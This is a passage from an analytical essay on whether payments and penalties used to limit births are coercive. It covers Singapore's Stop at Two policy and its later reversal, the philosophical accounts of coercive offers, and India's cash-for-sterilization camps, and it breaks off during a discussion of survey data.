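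Lower priority in school registration leaves a fourth child worse off than the relevant predicted baseline, which is the child's situation without the rule. The same child could then have been born and registered for school on the same terms as everyone else. Another possible defense of the policy is that the child has no ground for complaint, since the child would not exist if the parents had obeyed it, but the rule did not bring the child into existence.

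Popular schools do not have enough places for every child who applies. The government could have ranked applicants by how near they lived or whether they had a sibling at the school, which affect how useful a place there would be to them, whereas a mother's sterilization does not. The rule also gave mothers a reason to accept an operation for the sake of a child they already had, which is a different decision from whether they wanted another.

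### What another birth cost

Lee said in 1969 that people earning less than $200 a month should never have more than two children. Suppose a woman earns $200 a month and gives birth in a class C ward in late 1973. Eight weeks' pay is 200 × 12 ÷ 52 × 8, or about $369. In the table, she takes the full eight weeks off after every birth.

| | Second birth | Third birth | Fourth birth |
|---|---|---|---|
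| Delivery fee | $75 | $100 | $200 |
| Wages lost during leave | $0 | $369 | $369 |
| Total | $75 | $469 | $569 |

The third birth costs her $394 more than the second, almost two months' wages, and nearly all of the difference is lost pay. A woman without a paid job would face only the extra $25 in fees. Neither woman would lose tax relief until the fourth child. The delay in getting an apartment could matter more than any of these costs, but it has no obvious price.

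A government employee who was sterilized after her third birth could save the whole $469 if her doctor prescribed eight weeks of leave. Whether she could reasonably refuse sterilization would depend on her savings and her husband's wages.

The government defended the penalties by arguing that it left the decision to the couple. *Fertility Policies and Programmes* describes the 1968 limit on leave as a way of "discouraging rather than prohibiting large families". Couples could get contraceptives from government clinics, and sterilization required their consent. The government could also subsidize only a limited number of apartments and hospital beds, and the old rules had given the most help to people with the most children. Goh Chok Tong, a government minister, later told SMA News, the Singapore Medical Association's newsletter, that hospital fees would rise gradually so that nobody would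 be "priced out of medical care", and that class C patients would keep a subsidy of up to 50%.

Critics can reply that the same fee takes a larger share of a poor woman's income, and Singapore's fees did not rise equally. According to Kee, by 1975 a fourth delivery cost $120 more than a third in class C, but only $60 more in classes A and B. The increase was 60% of a month's pay for a class C patient earning $200 a month, and 6% for a class A patient earning $1,000 (an invented figure). The loss of maternity pay fell more evenly, since eight weeks' pay is the same share of any salary.

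Poor families could also have stronger reasons to want more children. Kee cites research in which workers with insecure jobs saw children as their main security for the future. If such a couple had a fourth child and paid the fee, nobody coerced them in Nozick's sense, but they still lost money they could hardly spare for a decision that may have been sensible in their circumstances. Showing that nobody was forced doesn't show that the burden was fair. That defense is also weak for a couple whose contraception failed and who then had to choose between an abortion and the penalties.

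### From penalties to rewards

On March 1, 1987, when the birth rate was well below replacement level, Goh announced a new policy, "Have three or more if you can afford it". The Straits Times report reprinted by AWARE lists tax breaks, more childcare centers, and the use of medical savings to pay for a third delivery. The government also removed the remaining disadvantages for third children in school registration. Tax breaks are worth most to people who owe tax, so the new policy, like the old delivery fees, favored better-off parents.

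Goh promised that no later change of policy would trap parents who now had a third child, and that couples who had stopped at two under the old policy would not suffer for having done so. He was acknowledging that people had made permanent decisions in response to temporary rules. But the promise couldn't help parents who had accepted sterilization for a school place and now wanted another child. It was also hard to keep when the reward for a third child was scarce. In April the housing board introduced a scheme to help families with a third child move to larger apartments, and if there were too few larger apartments, families with two children would have to wait longer.

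The rewards have since become much larger. Tan (2025), in *Will Singapore’s new Large Families Scheme spur more couples to have baby*, describes the benefits for a third or later child born from February 18, 2025. The child receives a $10,000 grant for preschool and healthcare, compared with $5,000 for a first or second child. The mother receives $5,000 in her medical savings account, and the family gets $1,000 a year in household credits while the child is aged one to six. In total, the family receives $16,000 more than it would for a second child.

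In purely financial terms, the $16,000 for a third child is Stop at Two in reverse. Taxpayers with two children help pay for a benefit they don't receive, so it works much like a charge for stopping at two. Someone who objected to the old fees only because they influenced a private decision should object to the $16,000 too. Having a child is as irreversible as sterilization, and a couple who has one partly for the money will still have costs long after the last credit arrives.

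There are still good reasons to judge the two policies differently. A couple who stops at two today keeps the ordinary grants, the delivery subsidy and the school places, so they lose nothing they need by refusing the reward. The new policy also gives families money when their expenses rise, whereas the old fees added to those expenses. Tan notes that the household credits also go to third and later children born from 2019 onward, before the scheme was announced. For their parents, the payment cannot be an inducement and only helps with the cost of a large family.

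Like the old school rule, the scheme treats children differently because of their birth order. A second child receives half the preschool and healthcare grant of a younger sibling. The second child hasn't lost anything, but might reasonably ask why a third child's preschool deserves more support. ThePrint's *Singapore expands child benefits, housing support as fertility rate drops to 0.87* (2026) describes a new package, announced in August 2026, that will pay up to $62,000 for every child born from April 2027, regardless of birth order. But childcare leave will rise with family size, from eight days a year for one child to 12 for three or more.

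Housing will continue to depend on family size. From February 2027, first-time applicants will get an extra chance in the ballot for public apartments for each child they have or are expecting. Each extra chance lowers the odds for couples without children, so rewarding some families penalizes others, as it did in 1973. Childless couples have a weaker complaint than families with four children had under the old rule, because the families now moving ahead of them probably need the space more.

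## Whether an offer can coerce a person with no good alternative

A couple in Singapore can turn down today's rewards for a third child and go on living as before. A man whose children are hungry can also turn down money for a vasectomy without being punished, but he may feel that he has no more choice than if someone had threatened him. Some philosophers think he could be right. They use the term "coercive offer" for a proposal that coerces the recipient even though refusing it leaves him no worse off than he would be expected to be without it.

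If coercion takes away freedom, it is hard to see how an offer could coerce anyone, because an offer adds an option. Before the proposal, the man could only stay hungry, and now he can choose to have the operation and eat instead. Nozick argued that a rational person would normally be willing to receive an offer, even a poor one, because he can decline it, whereas nobody would be willing to meet a robber.

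The hungry man's desperation isn't enough to show that the offer coerces him. Pugh (2018), in *Coercion and the Neurocorrective Offer*, gives the example of patients who must choose between an unpleasant treatment and death. Their alternatives are at least as bad as his, but doctors don't coerce them by offering treatment, and their consent is valid. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* notes that a surgeon's offer to save a patient's life is irresistible because it is so good for the patient. Anyone who thinks that some offers coerce has to explain how the hungry man's case differs from these.

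### Keeping someone from a better option

Zimmerman's explanation is that an offer coerces when the person making it is keeping the recipient from something better. He judges proposals by the predicted baseline, so he accepts that Nozick's slave owner, who will skip a beating in return for some task, is making an offer. He thinks it coerces the slave if four conditions hold:

1. The slave would rather have the proposal than not have it, so it is an offer.
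2. He would strongly prefer to have started from some other situation, such as not being a slave.
3. That other situation is feasible, given the technology and economy of the time.
4. The owner is actively preventing him from being in it.

Zimmerman illustrates the last condition with two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a worker from the mainland, abandons him on the beach, and the next day offers him a miserable job as an alternative to starving. The other owner had no part in the kidnapping but finds the worker on the beach and makes the same offer. The worker has the same choice in both cases, and both owners may be exploiting him. But Zimmerman thinks only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper took away his chance of a better job.

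Someone can prevent another person from having a better option without using force. Zimmerman imagines a man who secretly removes the life jacket from the boat of someone who can't swim and, when the boat capsizes, demands that person's life savings for a rescue. He also thinks that someone who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges an outrageous price is coercing his customers. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's penicillin, the same price would be exploitative but not coercive.

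The proposer's intentions may also matter. One prosecutor charges a man with heroin trafficking because the evidence is strong, and later decides to offer him a lesser charge in return for testimony. Another has a weak case and brings the same charge to scare the man into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor makes a coercive offer, though he admits he doesn't know whether intention matters in every case. Two governments that cut food aid could differ in the same way, if one has run out of money and the other wants to fill its sterilization clinics.

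Lawrence Alexander objected in 1983 that Zimmerman's account covers too much, as Anderson explains in an encyclopedia entry on coercive wage offers. An employer could give all his capital to his workers, who would surely strongly prefer that to working for wages. By keeping it, he prevents them from having a feasible situation they would strongly prefer, so nearly every wage offer would be coercive on Zimmerman's account. Zimmerman could reply that declining to give something away is different from preventing someone from having it. But he left open which of the two investors do when they deny workers the money to buy their own factory. The same difficulty arises when a landowner locks his granary during a famine, because he is only keeping what belongs to him, but his neighbors would be able to eat if he left it unlocked.

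Anderson adds that when many employers compete, a single employer can rarely restrict a worker's options much. If wage offers are still coercive, the cause may be the structure of the economy rather than any one employer's act. Zimmerman partly anticipated this by comparing the worker's situation with one in which no employer made such offers, rather than one in which a single employer had stayed away. Suppose that five aid agencies in a district all require sterilization in return for food. Each agency can truthfully say that a woman would face the same choice if that agency left, but she would be much better off if all five dropped the condition.

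The American law professor Robert Hale had accepted an even broader conclusion in 1923. Property is a legal power to exclude other people from things they may need, so Hale thought that owners coerce others when they set terms for access, and that workers coerce employers when they withhold their labor. He didn't mean this as a criticism of either group. But by the same reasoning, a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it.

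A recent reply to Hale agrees that property involves coercion but argues that the moral importance of this coercion varies. It matters more if the person loses an important option, has few alternatives, or is directly controlled by someone else. A worker whose only possible employer pays starvation wages has a serious complaint, while one with many possible employers and unemployment insurance has a slight one. On this approach, a payment for sterilization becomes more troubling as other ways of getting food disappear, and there is no need to find the exact point at which it becomes coercive.

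### When every alternative is unacceptable

Joel Feinberg thought an offer could coerce even if the person making it did not cause the recipient's troubles. In his best-known example, a woman's child will die without expensive surgery, and a millionaire will pay for it if she becomes his mistress for a time. The millionaire did not make the child ill or the mother poor, so on Zimmerman's account he does not coerce her. Feinberg compares him with a gunman who will shoot the child unless the mother has sex with him. The mother finds the two proposals equally repugnant and equally hard to refuse.

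According to Pugh, Feinberg considers an offer coercive in effect when the recipient's only alternative is a very great evil, not merely the loss of something good. For her, the benefit offered must also far outweigh the harm of doing what the proposer demands. The offer is coercive in intent if the proposer means to force her to comply. Feinberg denies that coercion must reduce a person's overall freedom. In his example, a millionaire gives a mother a way to save her child that she didn't have before, and Feinberg thinks the millionaire still coerces her.

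Feinberg does not conclude that her consent is invalid. He thinks consent is almost always invalid when the proposer deliberately created the other person's weakness, but often remains valid when the proposer only takes advantage of a weakness that already existed. Feinberg's *Failures of Consent*, a chapter of his 1986 book *Harm to Self*, also explains how the same consent can be good enough for one purpose and not another. If someone gets a man who dreads a pat on the back to sign over his property by threatening him with one, a court might reasonably acquit that person of extortion but order the property returned. This solution is less useful for sterilization, because a court can't order a clinic to restore a man's fertility.

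Serena Olsaretti, a political philosopher, holds that a person's choice is non-voluntary if she makes it because she believes she has no acceptable alternative. The standard of acceptability is objective. Going without food or shelter is unacceptable, but a rich man who can't bear to fly economy has an acceptable alternative to a private jet. A woman who would starve without her job still does it voluntarily if she would do it even with other good options, because the lack of alternatives isn't her reason for doing it.

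In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), Olsaretti argues that people can be free without being able to choose voluntarily, and that some non-voluntary choices are not coerced. In a hostile review, *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, de Jasay objects that on her view a person can be forced without anyone forcing him. But people ordinarily say that a captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm was forced to do it, even though no one forced him.

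Olsaretti's main concern is responsibility. She writes in *The Concept of Voluntariness* that people should not have to bear certain bad consequences of their choices unless they chose voluntarily. Suppose a man accepts a vasectomy to feed his two children, and one of them later dies. On her view, the clinic can't dismiss his regret by telling him that he knew what he was agreeing to.

Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy requires an adequate range of options. He imagines a woman on a desert island who spends all her time escaping a wild animal that hunts her. All her decisions are about staying alive, so she has little chance to decide what kind of life to lead. On his account, one more way to survive would not give her an adequate range of options.

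G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, argued that people can be free individually but not as a group. A city might have more jobs than there are laborers trying to leave a village, so any one laborer could go. But if it doesn't have enough jobs for all the laborers in the village, they are collectively unfree to leave. A clinic that pays men to have vasectomies could then truthfully say that each of them could have moved to the city instead, even though most would have failed if they had all tried.

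Olsaretti's account raises a practical difficulty if non-voluntary agreements don't bind anyone. Bornschein (2022) argues in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* that libertarians who adopted Olsaretti's account would have to treat many contracts with extremely poor people as unenforceable, including contracts between two poor people. That would make it harder for poor people to borrow money or start businesses.

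In a case devised by Gordon Barnes, a traveler lost in the desert has no choice but to follow a guide who offers to lead him out. Olsaretti thinks that the guide does the traveler no injustice by making this offer, but would do him an injustice by demanding ten years of work at subsistence wages in return, because the guide would then be contributing, intentionally and avoidably, to forcing the traveler. Bornschein doubts this, since the traveler has no alternative only because he is lost, and the guide didn't cause that. But the guide did choose the terms, and he could have led the traveler out without demanding the ten years.

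### The case that offers never coerce

Wertheimer and the bioethicist Franklin Miller think all of this uses the word "coercion" too broadly. In *Payment for research participation* (2008), they argue that an offer of payment is never coercive, though it may be an undue inducement. As in Wertheimer's earlier account, they hold that a proposal coerces someone only if the proposer threatens to violate her rights or fail in an obligation to her, and she has no reasonable alternative to accepting.

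A starving man offered money for a vasectomy may have no acceptable alternative. But if the clinic owes him nothing, it doesn't violate his rights by withholding the money when he refuses. Wertheimer and Miller (2014), in *There are (STILL) no coercive offers*, compare such cases with surgery that a patient needs to survive. The patient may say she has no choice, but nobody concludes that she can't consent. According to Bioethics Today's *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?*, most ethicists who write about payments for research hold that genuine offers cannot coerce.

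A government might ban such payments to protect poor people from coercion. But if the man would rather have the operation than watch his children go hungry, a ban takes away his best option without giving him another way to feed them. A critic may still be right that he should never have had to make such a choice.

Many people who review medical research disagree with the philosophers. *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (Millum and Garnett, 2019) cites a survey of ethics board members, researchers and others who work with human subjects. Of those surveyed, 65% said a payment is coercive if people take part only because of it, and 82% said it is coercive if it makes people feel they have no reasonable alternative. The first standard would make most wages coercive. The second is closer to the accounts of Feinberg and Olsaretti.

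Millum and Garnett try to show that both sides are partly right. They accept Wertheimer and Miller's definition for coercion that invalidates consent, and set out conditions for the other kind that Garnett had described, being subject to someone else's will. On their account, a man who accepts money for a vasectomy is subject to the payer's will if:

- he accepts because it is his only way to avoid something he considers unacceptably bad;
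- the payer got him to accept by helping to make this true, which an offer can do by itself; and
- the payer's reasons for wanting him to accept are not all reasons that also move him.

The condition about reasons helps explain why the surgeon's patient differs from the hungry man. If the surgeon operates to save her life, both want the same thing. She also needs the operation itself, whereas the man needs food and agrees to the vasectomy only to get it. A man who already wanted no more children would share at least part of a clinic's purpose, though perhaps not the purpose of an official with a quota to fill.

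The benefits of an offer can outweigh the disadvantage of being subject to another's will. Millum and Garnett describe uninsured patients with HIV who can get lifesaving drugs only by joining a study of immune disorders that they have no interest in. The researchers use the patients' need for the drugs to recruit them, but the study is clearly permissible and probably praiseworthy.

In another of Millum and Garnett's examples, researchers offer $100 for joining a drug trial in a place where most people live on less than a dollar a day. An ethics committee thinks this is coercive and wants the payment cut. Millum and Garnett reply that the pressure comes from how bad the alternative is, not from the size of the payment. Someone desperate enough to do degrading work for a dollar is just as subject to her employer's will as someone who would do it only for more than $100, and she ends up with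 less money.

They do accept that a payment which only covers a person's costs cannot lift her out of poverty, because it leaves her no better off. This gives compensation payments an advantage over incentives in population programs. But the difference may disappear in a famine, when a laborer without work has no wages for the payment to replace.

One objection to Millum and Garnett's proposal is that people who say they were coerced usually mean that someone wronged them, not just that their lives went less well in one respect. If so, "coercion" is a misleading name for the real harm that Millum and Garnett have identified.

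### Forced, by whom, and with what consent

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether a person was forced to choose as he did, whether the proposer forced him, and whether his consent is valid. A patient who needs surgery to survive is forced to accept it by her illness, not by the surgeon, and her consent is valid. Zimmerman's kidnapper forces the worker to take the job, and the worker's agreement doesn't bind him. If a stranger demands a drowning man's life savings for an easy rescue, Zimmerman thinks the man's promise to pay is probably void because the terms are so exploitative, even though the stranger hasn't coerced him.

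A person can also give valid consent under a real threat. Kiener's *Coercion* gives the example of someone who threatens to break a woman's window unless she consents to something. The threat wrongs her, but it may be too weak to invalidate her consent, particularly if she could refuse and claim the cost of the window afterward.

People can largely agree about consent and still disagree about coercion, as the dispute over medical treatment for sex offenders shows. In Germany and the Czech Republic, some detained offenders have requested surgical castration, which may improve their chances of release. According to the forum post *Medical treatment to address future sex offending risk*, the British government said in 2026 that it was exploring mandatory or incentivized treatment.

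The ethicist John McMillan compared a psychiatrist who discusses castration and early release with an offender to Feinberg's millionaire. The psychiatrist isn't responsible for the detention but might use it to influence the offender's decision, and McMillan thinks this could be coercive. Wertheimer and Miller disagree because they think the state is entitled to detain a dangerous offender, so one who refuses castration only remains in detention that is already justified.

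Pugh points out that both sides think the offender can give valid consent. Wertheimer and Miller use this to help show that nobody coerced him, but McMillan follows Feinberg in thinking that consent can be valid despite some coercion. In *Surgical castration, coercive offers and coercive effects*, McMillan (2014) replies that something besides whether consent is voluntary may matter morally in these cases. Pugh notes that it is difficult to say what this is. It can't simply be that the state dominates the offender, because imprisonment already does that, and most people think imprisonment can be justified.

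Lene Bomann-Larsen suggests that some offers disrespect a person even if he accepts them freely. On her view, the state may offer an offender treatment for the behavior he has to answer for, but not for other behavior. This would help explain what was wrong with making Norplant a condition of probation. A woman convicted of theft has to answer to the state for stealing, but not for whether she has another child. Jesper Ryberg and Thomas Petersen reply that the criminal justice system may have a broader purpose of preventing crime. That could justify more kinds of treatment, but it's hard to see how it would justify contraception for a woman convicted of theft.

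Some critics regard a woman's consent to Norplant as illusory when the alternative is prison. Wertheimer and Miller would first ask whether she deserves the prison sentence. If she does, probation with the implant is an offer that improves her position, and her consent can be valid. But if a judge threatens a longer sentence than she deserves to make the implant more attractive, he is coercing her.

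Zimmerman's account might make the offer coercive even if the sentence was just, since the state was actively keeping the offender from being free. Pugh notes that the result could depend on whether the state imprisons people in order to make them accept treatment. Shaw (2014) also asks whether the state intends the prospect of early release to induce the offender to agree. A government could imprison someone for good reasons and still use her imprisonment to induce her to agree.

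### A month's wages for a vasectomy

Suppose that a landless laborer has two children and would like a third. He accepts a month's wages for a vasectomy, and he does it only for the money. The accounts can be compared by changing his circumstances and what the payer has done:

- **Ordinary year:** He has work and can feed his family.
- **Famine nobody caused:** He has neither work nor food, and the payer can't help him in any other way.
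- **Avoidable hunger:** There is a famine, and the payer could feed the district without conditions but doesn't.
- **Relief cut:** The payer was feeding him and stopped so that more men would accept the operation.

| | Ordinary year | Famine nobody caused | Avoidable hunger | Relief cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | Not coercive | Not coercive | Not coercive, unless withholding food counts as prevention | Coercive |
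| Feinberg | Not coercive | Coercive in effect; consent often valid | Coercive if the payer uses his hunger; consent often valid | Coercive; consent almost always invalid |
| Olsaretti | Voluntary | Non-voluntary, but the payer does no injustice | Non-voluntary and unjust | Non-voluntary and unjust |
| Wertheimer and Miller | Not coercive | Not coercive | Coercive only if the payer owes him relief | Coercive only if the payer owed him relief |
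| Millum and Garnett | Not subject to the payer's will | Subject to it; consent valid | Subject to it; consent valid unless relief is owed | Subject to it; consent valid unless relief was owed |

Under all five accounts, the payer does not coerce the laborer in an ordinary year, provided the laborer's ordinary life is acceptable. Many landless workers run short of food before the harvest even in a good year. If the laborer accepts the money in one of those weeks to feed his children, his choice is non-voluntary by Olsaretti's standard, though the same choice a month later might have been voluntary.

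Cases like the famine that nobody caused are rarer than they look, because a payer who can offer a month's wages could usually give the money without asking for a vasectomy. One exception is a clinic with a grant that it may legally spend only on sterilization. The clinic can't relieve the laborer's hunger in any other way, but the donor who restricted the grant perhaps could have. If so, the donor doesn't have the clinic's excuse.

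This also limits the argument against banning such payments. If the clinic has nothing else to give, a ban leaves the laborer hungrier, and Wertheimer and Miller have a strong case for letting him decide. But a payer who could feed the district could instead do so unconditionally and still offer a vasectomy to anyone who wants one. Such a payer's defense that the conditional payment is better than nothing is unconvincing, because the laborer would get nothing only if the payer withheld the food.

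For Wertheimer and Miller, whether an offer is coercive depends on whether the payer already owes the person relief. A government probably has a duty to feed its citizens in a famine, so if it makes sterilization a condition of getting food, it proposes to neglect its duty to anyone who refuses. A foreign charity may have no such duty. Suppose it has fed a village for years out of generosity, and stops so that more men will accept its money for vasectomies. By Wertheimer and Miller's definition, the offer isn't coercive, since the charity never owed the villagers food. Zimmerman would say it is, because the villagers would still have food if the charity had not set out to make them need its money.

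Zimmerman's answer seems better here. The charity deliberately made the villagers hungry enough to accept, and it is hard to believe that their consent is sound merely because the food was once a gift. Wertheimer and Miller could reply that villagers who had relied on the food, for example by selling their tools, had acquired a claim to it. They would then agree with Zimmerman, but only about those villagers.

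The accounts disagree less about what a careful payer should do. Unlike a lifesaving operation, a vasectomy is rarely urgent, so a clinic can feed the laborer now and ask him to come back after the harvest. If he still wants the month's wages when he has work and food, he can accept them without acting out of hunger. If he doesn't come back, the clinic has good reason to think he would have consented because he was hungry.

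## Cash for sterilization in India

In the early 1970s, vasectomy camps in India offered poor men roughly a month's income for the operation. Payments had started much smaller. In the 1950s, Madras State, now Tamil Nadu, paid people 30 rupees to be sterilized. *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India* (2021), by the historian Mytheli Sreenivas, connects Madras's sterilization policy with R. A. Gopalaswami, a state official who had earlier run the national census. He thought some people could be left to use contraceptives on their own, but that the government would have to rely on surgery to limit births among "the large mass of the people". So even if the 30 rupees covered lost wages and aftercare, officials probably also hoped it would persuade people to have the operation. The starting date is uncertain. *Pattern and correlates of out-of-pocket payment (OOP) on female sterilization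 in India* (Mohanty, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) puts the first Madras payment at 10 rupees, in 1952.

In October 1966, the national Health Ministry announced that it would pay states 11 rupees for each IUD insertion, which they could divide among the woman, the medical staff and the recruiter. The Lok Sabha Estimates Committee's *Family Planning Programme* (1972), a report by members of the lower house of parliament, also lists 30 rupees for a vasectomy and 40 for a tubectomy. In 1968–69 the states spent 58.3 million rupees on about 2.1 million insertions and sterilizations, or about 27 rupees each. The person who had the procedure usually got only part of that amount.

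The IUD payment did not keep the device popular for long. Doctors inserted about 813,000 IUDs in 1965–66, before the payment began, and about 910,000 in 1966–67, when it started. The number then fell to about 669,000 in 1967–68, the first full year of payments, and 479,000 the year after. Women complained of bleeding and pain, and some had heard that the device caused cancer. Evidently poor women did not accept a method just because it came with cash, though their response to a share of 11 rupees is weak evidence of how they would have responded to a larger sum. Harry Levin, a consultant to the Population Council, an American organization that promoted the IUD, had suggested rewards such as ballpoint pens and small plastic gadgets. Such gifts are not coercive, but the suggestion is objectionable because it implies a low opinion of how women decide about their own bodies.

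Sterilizations rose from 0.89 million in 1966–67 to 1.84 million the next year, then fell for three years in a row while the payments continued. The ministry told the Lok Sabha Estimates Committee that acceptance rose wherever states introduced or raised payments, and fell when Tamil Nadu and Bihar cut them. But it admitted that it had not studied the question directly.

### The Ernakulam camps

The best-known vasectomy camps were organized by S. S. Krishnakumar, the collector (chief government official) of Ernakulam district in Kerala. Over 15,000 men had vasectomies at the first camp, in November and December 1970. That was about one in 11 of the district's eligible men with more than two children.

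Krishnakumar planned the second camp, in July 1971, as a month-long festival. The organizers set up 501 local committees, sent teams from house to house, and gave each village council a date and a target. Free transport brought the men to Ernakulam, where they marched to the town hall with music and folk dancing. Surgeons operated in 50 cubicles inside the hall. The organizers had hoped for 20,000 vasectomies, and Sreenivas reports that more than 63,000 were performed.

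Most of the money went to the men themselves, as the Lok Sabha Estimates Committee's figures for each operation show:

| | Rupees |
|---|---|
| Acceptor, in money and goods | 100 |
| Recruiter | 10 |
| All other costs | 15 |
| Total | 125 |

The aid organization CARE contributed 50 of the 125 rupees, and the state and national governments paid the rest. The men sterilized also entered a lottery with 101 prizes, including a first prize worth 10,000 rupees. That was more than eight years' income for a man earning 100 rupees a month, but it cost the organizers about 0.16 rupees for each of the 63,000 men.

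Suppose such a man works 25 days a month, so he earns 4 rupees a day. If he rests for a week and misses six days of work, he loses 24 rupees. The camp provided free transport and meals, so he has few other costs and gains about 76 rupees overall. If the assumed working days are right, about a quarter of the payment compensates him for lost wages and the rest is incentive.

The Tata Iron and Steel Company gave a female employee who had a tubectomy a week's special leave and 200 rupees in cash. If the leave was on full pay, it replaced her wages, so nearly all of the 200 rupees was an incentive rather than compensation.

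It is hard to tell how much of the turnout at the Ernakulam camps was due to the money. The men also had free transport, the company of their neighbors, and the encouragement of almost every local leader. Mass publicity may have reduced their embarrassment about the operation, and some may have found it awkward to refuse the officials who organized the camps. The ministry called the camps a very interesting experiment, but wanted to try them in about 25 more districts before recommending them nationally.

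Some men may also have misunderstood what they were giving up. A footnote in the Lok Sabha Estimates Committee's report describes sterilization as reversible. At the July camp, 117 people who had been sterilized earlier registered for surgery to restore their fertility, but surgeons could operate on only a few. If recruiters also described vasectomy as reversible, men were paid 100 rupees for something much more serious than they had been led to believe.

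### Need and acceptance

Most of the men at vasectomy camps gave their occupation as laborer, and most had monthly incomes below 100 rupees. The camps paid 70 to 150 rupees, according to Sreenivas, so for many men the payment was worth a month's income or more. This doesn't establish that they came out of need, because poor men were common in the villages where recruiters worked. Comparing them with equally poor neighbors who stayed away would be more informative, particularly if the comparison recorded who was in debt or short of food.

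The timing of the vasectomies is better evidence. Sreenivas reports that attendance at the camps tended to rise during agricultural crises and shortages. She also cites evidence from drought-stricken parts of Bihar, Madhya Pradesh and Orissa that starving women may have accepted IUDs as an alternative to hunger. Laborers were poor even in good years, so their poverty alone can't explain the rise in attendance.

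But a bad harvest changes several things at once. During a shortage, a couple may decide that they cannot feed another child and want contraception even without a payment. A laborer without work loses no wages while he recovers, so he gains more from the same 100 rupees. Officials may also have held more camps when they knew that people were short of money. Hunger probably led some men to accept, but the timing can't show how many.

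Those men's choice was non-voluntary by Olsaretti's standard. The government had a weaker excuse than a clinic whose grant covers only sterilization, because it could have spent some of the vasectomy money on food or paid work for the same people. If the government owed them relief, Wertheimer and Miller could also call its proposal coercive. Zimmerman would ask whether officials had withheld food or work from the men to fill the camps, and a rise in attendance during a drought is not enough to show that they had.

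In the mid-1970s, budget shortfalls led the government to withdraw the payments, and vasectomies fell sharply. Salve and Shekhar (2023), in *Disappearing male sterilization in India*, count about 612,000 vasectomies in 1974–75. In the 11 months to February 1972, the country had recorded 2 million sterilizations of men and women together. Sreenivas takes the fall as a sign that the payment was responsible for men's decisions. The fall is good evidence that the money mattered to many men, but it doesn't show why. Attendance would fall if the payment had tempted men who didn't want a vasectomy, but also if it had allowed men who did want one to take time off work. If the cuts also ended the free buses and the publicity, their loss would account for part of the fall.

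Interviews with people who accepted sterilization can separate some of these reasons. Gandotra's *Mass Vasectomy Camp* (1975) covers camps in Baroda District, Gujarat, between November 1971 and January 1972, with a sample of 613 rural men and 222 men from Baroda city. The rural men had received 60 to 90 rupees, sometimes with a bucket or a dhoti (a cloth wrapped around the waist and legs). The payment was an added attraction for 92% of them, and only 8% said they might have had the operation without it. Among the city men, it was an added attraction for 66%.

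This is close to the question Hardee and colleagues would ask, and the answers suggest that the payment made a difference to most of the rural men. The answers don't show what the men needed the money for. The word "additional" also implies that they had other reasons, some of which may have been unwelcome. About a quarter of the rural men said that staff of the collector's office, the revenue department or the police had influenced them most.

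Thirty-nine percent of the rural men were unlikely to have had more children anyway. In nearly half of these cases, the wife had passed menopause. Other couples had become infertile, some men had no wife, and in a few cases the man or his wife had already been sterilized. Gandotra concludes that excluding these men would have saved money and made almost no difference to the number of births.

Seventy rupees for a minor operation may have been a good bargain for a man whose wife was past menopause. He probably did not expect to have more children, so his acceptance is poor evidence of coercion even if he came only for the money. A young widower had much more to lose, because he might have remarried and wanted children.

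The rural camps also attracted men with smaller families. About 22% of the men sterilized there had two or fewer living children, including 2.6% who had none, compared with about 12% with two or fewer in the district's regular sterilization program in 1968. Gandotra suggests that the larger payments, pressure from the organizers or less fear of the operation could explain the difference, and writes that coercion in some cases "may not be ruled out".

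Baroda's city government paid more to men with fewer children. A man with two children received an extra 100 rupees, a man with three received 50, and a man with more received 25. The city also offered additional sums to its own employees, beggars, and people with leprosy, mental disorders or major disabilities. Paying someone more because he has leprosy implies that his children would be less welcome than other people's, which wrongs him even if he is glad of the money. Some of the people with mental disorders may also not have understood the operation well enough to consent.

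### What the government pays now

After the forced sterilizations of the Emergency, vasectomy became rare. According to Salve and Shekhar, it made up 80.5% of sterilizations in 1966–1970 but only 13.4% in 1986–1990. In 2019–20, government records showed about 55,000 sterilizations of men and 3.4 million of women.

The government has tried to reverse this partly by paying men more. The table gives the amounts that Mohanty and colleagues report were paid to the person sterilized at public facilities. The "priority states" are those the government singled out for extra attention.

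| | Tubectomy | Vasectomy |
|---|---|---|
| 2007, all states | 600 | 1,100 |
| 2015–16, priority states | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| 2015–16, other states | 600 | 1,100 |

The highest rate for sterilization in a more recent schedule is 3,000 rupees, yet few men accept. In Tamil Nadu, where a man receives 1,100 rupees, The Quint reports only 863 vasectomies in 2021–22. Salve and Shekhar blame the history of coercion, social stigma and misconceptions about the operation. They also say health workers, rather than the amount of money, persuade women to be sterilized.

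This is a reason not to assume that poor people can't refuse cash, but it doesn't settle what happened at Ernakulam. At a hypothetical present-day wage of 500 rupees a day, 1,100 rupees is about two days' pay for a laborer, whereas the 1971 payment was worth a month's income to many of the men who took it.

Some local campaigns offer more. Deccan Herald describes a camp where men received a watch and a steel plate, together worth 425 rupees, on top of the usual 1,100 rupees. The Hindu's *Awareness, increased allowance for vasectomy reduce family planning burden on women* reports that more men have been choosing vasectomy in Coimbatore, where the allowance is 3,100 rupees. An awareness campaign preceded the increase, so it is again unclear what the money contributed. Sarma (2026) finds from fieldwork in Assam that vasectomy campaigns there selectively target marginalized men.

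The government says it compensates people who are sterilized for lost wages and other costs. Mohanty and colleagues go further and say that the payment involves no coercion, because it is too small to make people seek sterilization out of financial need. Their survey can't establish this, because it had no questions about why women had accepted or how much pay they had lost. A woman who has run out of food may also need a sum that most people would consider small.

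### How many women come out ahead

Woskie and Roseman's finding that 46.8% of the women who were paid received more than they spent looks like a mistake. Their data come from the 2019–21 national survey and cover 188,569 sterilized women. In every type of facility, the published figure is only slightly higher than the share of women who received nothing:

| Place of operation | Received a payment | Received nothing | Published share who gained, of those paid | Share who gained if the figure is reversed |
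|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55.7% | 44.3% | 46.8% | 96% |
| Sterilization camp | 74.8% | 25.2% | 27.5% | 97% |
| Public hospital | 63.5% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 96% |
| Community health center | 72.9% | 27.1% | 30.6% | 95% |
| Primary health center | 68.2% | 31.8% | 34.1% | 97% |
| Private hospital | 5.5% | 94.5% | 95.0% | 91% |

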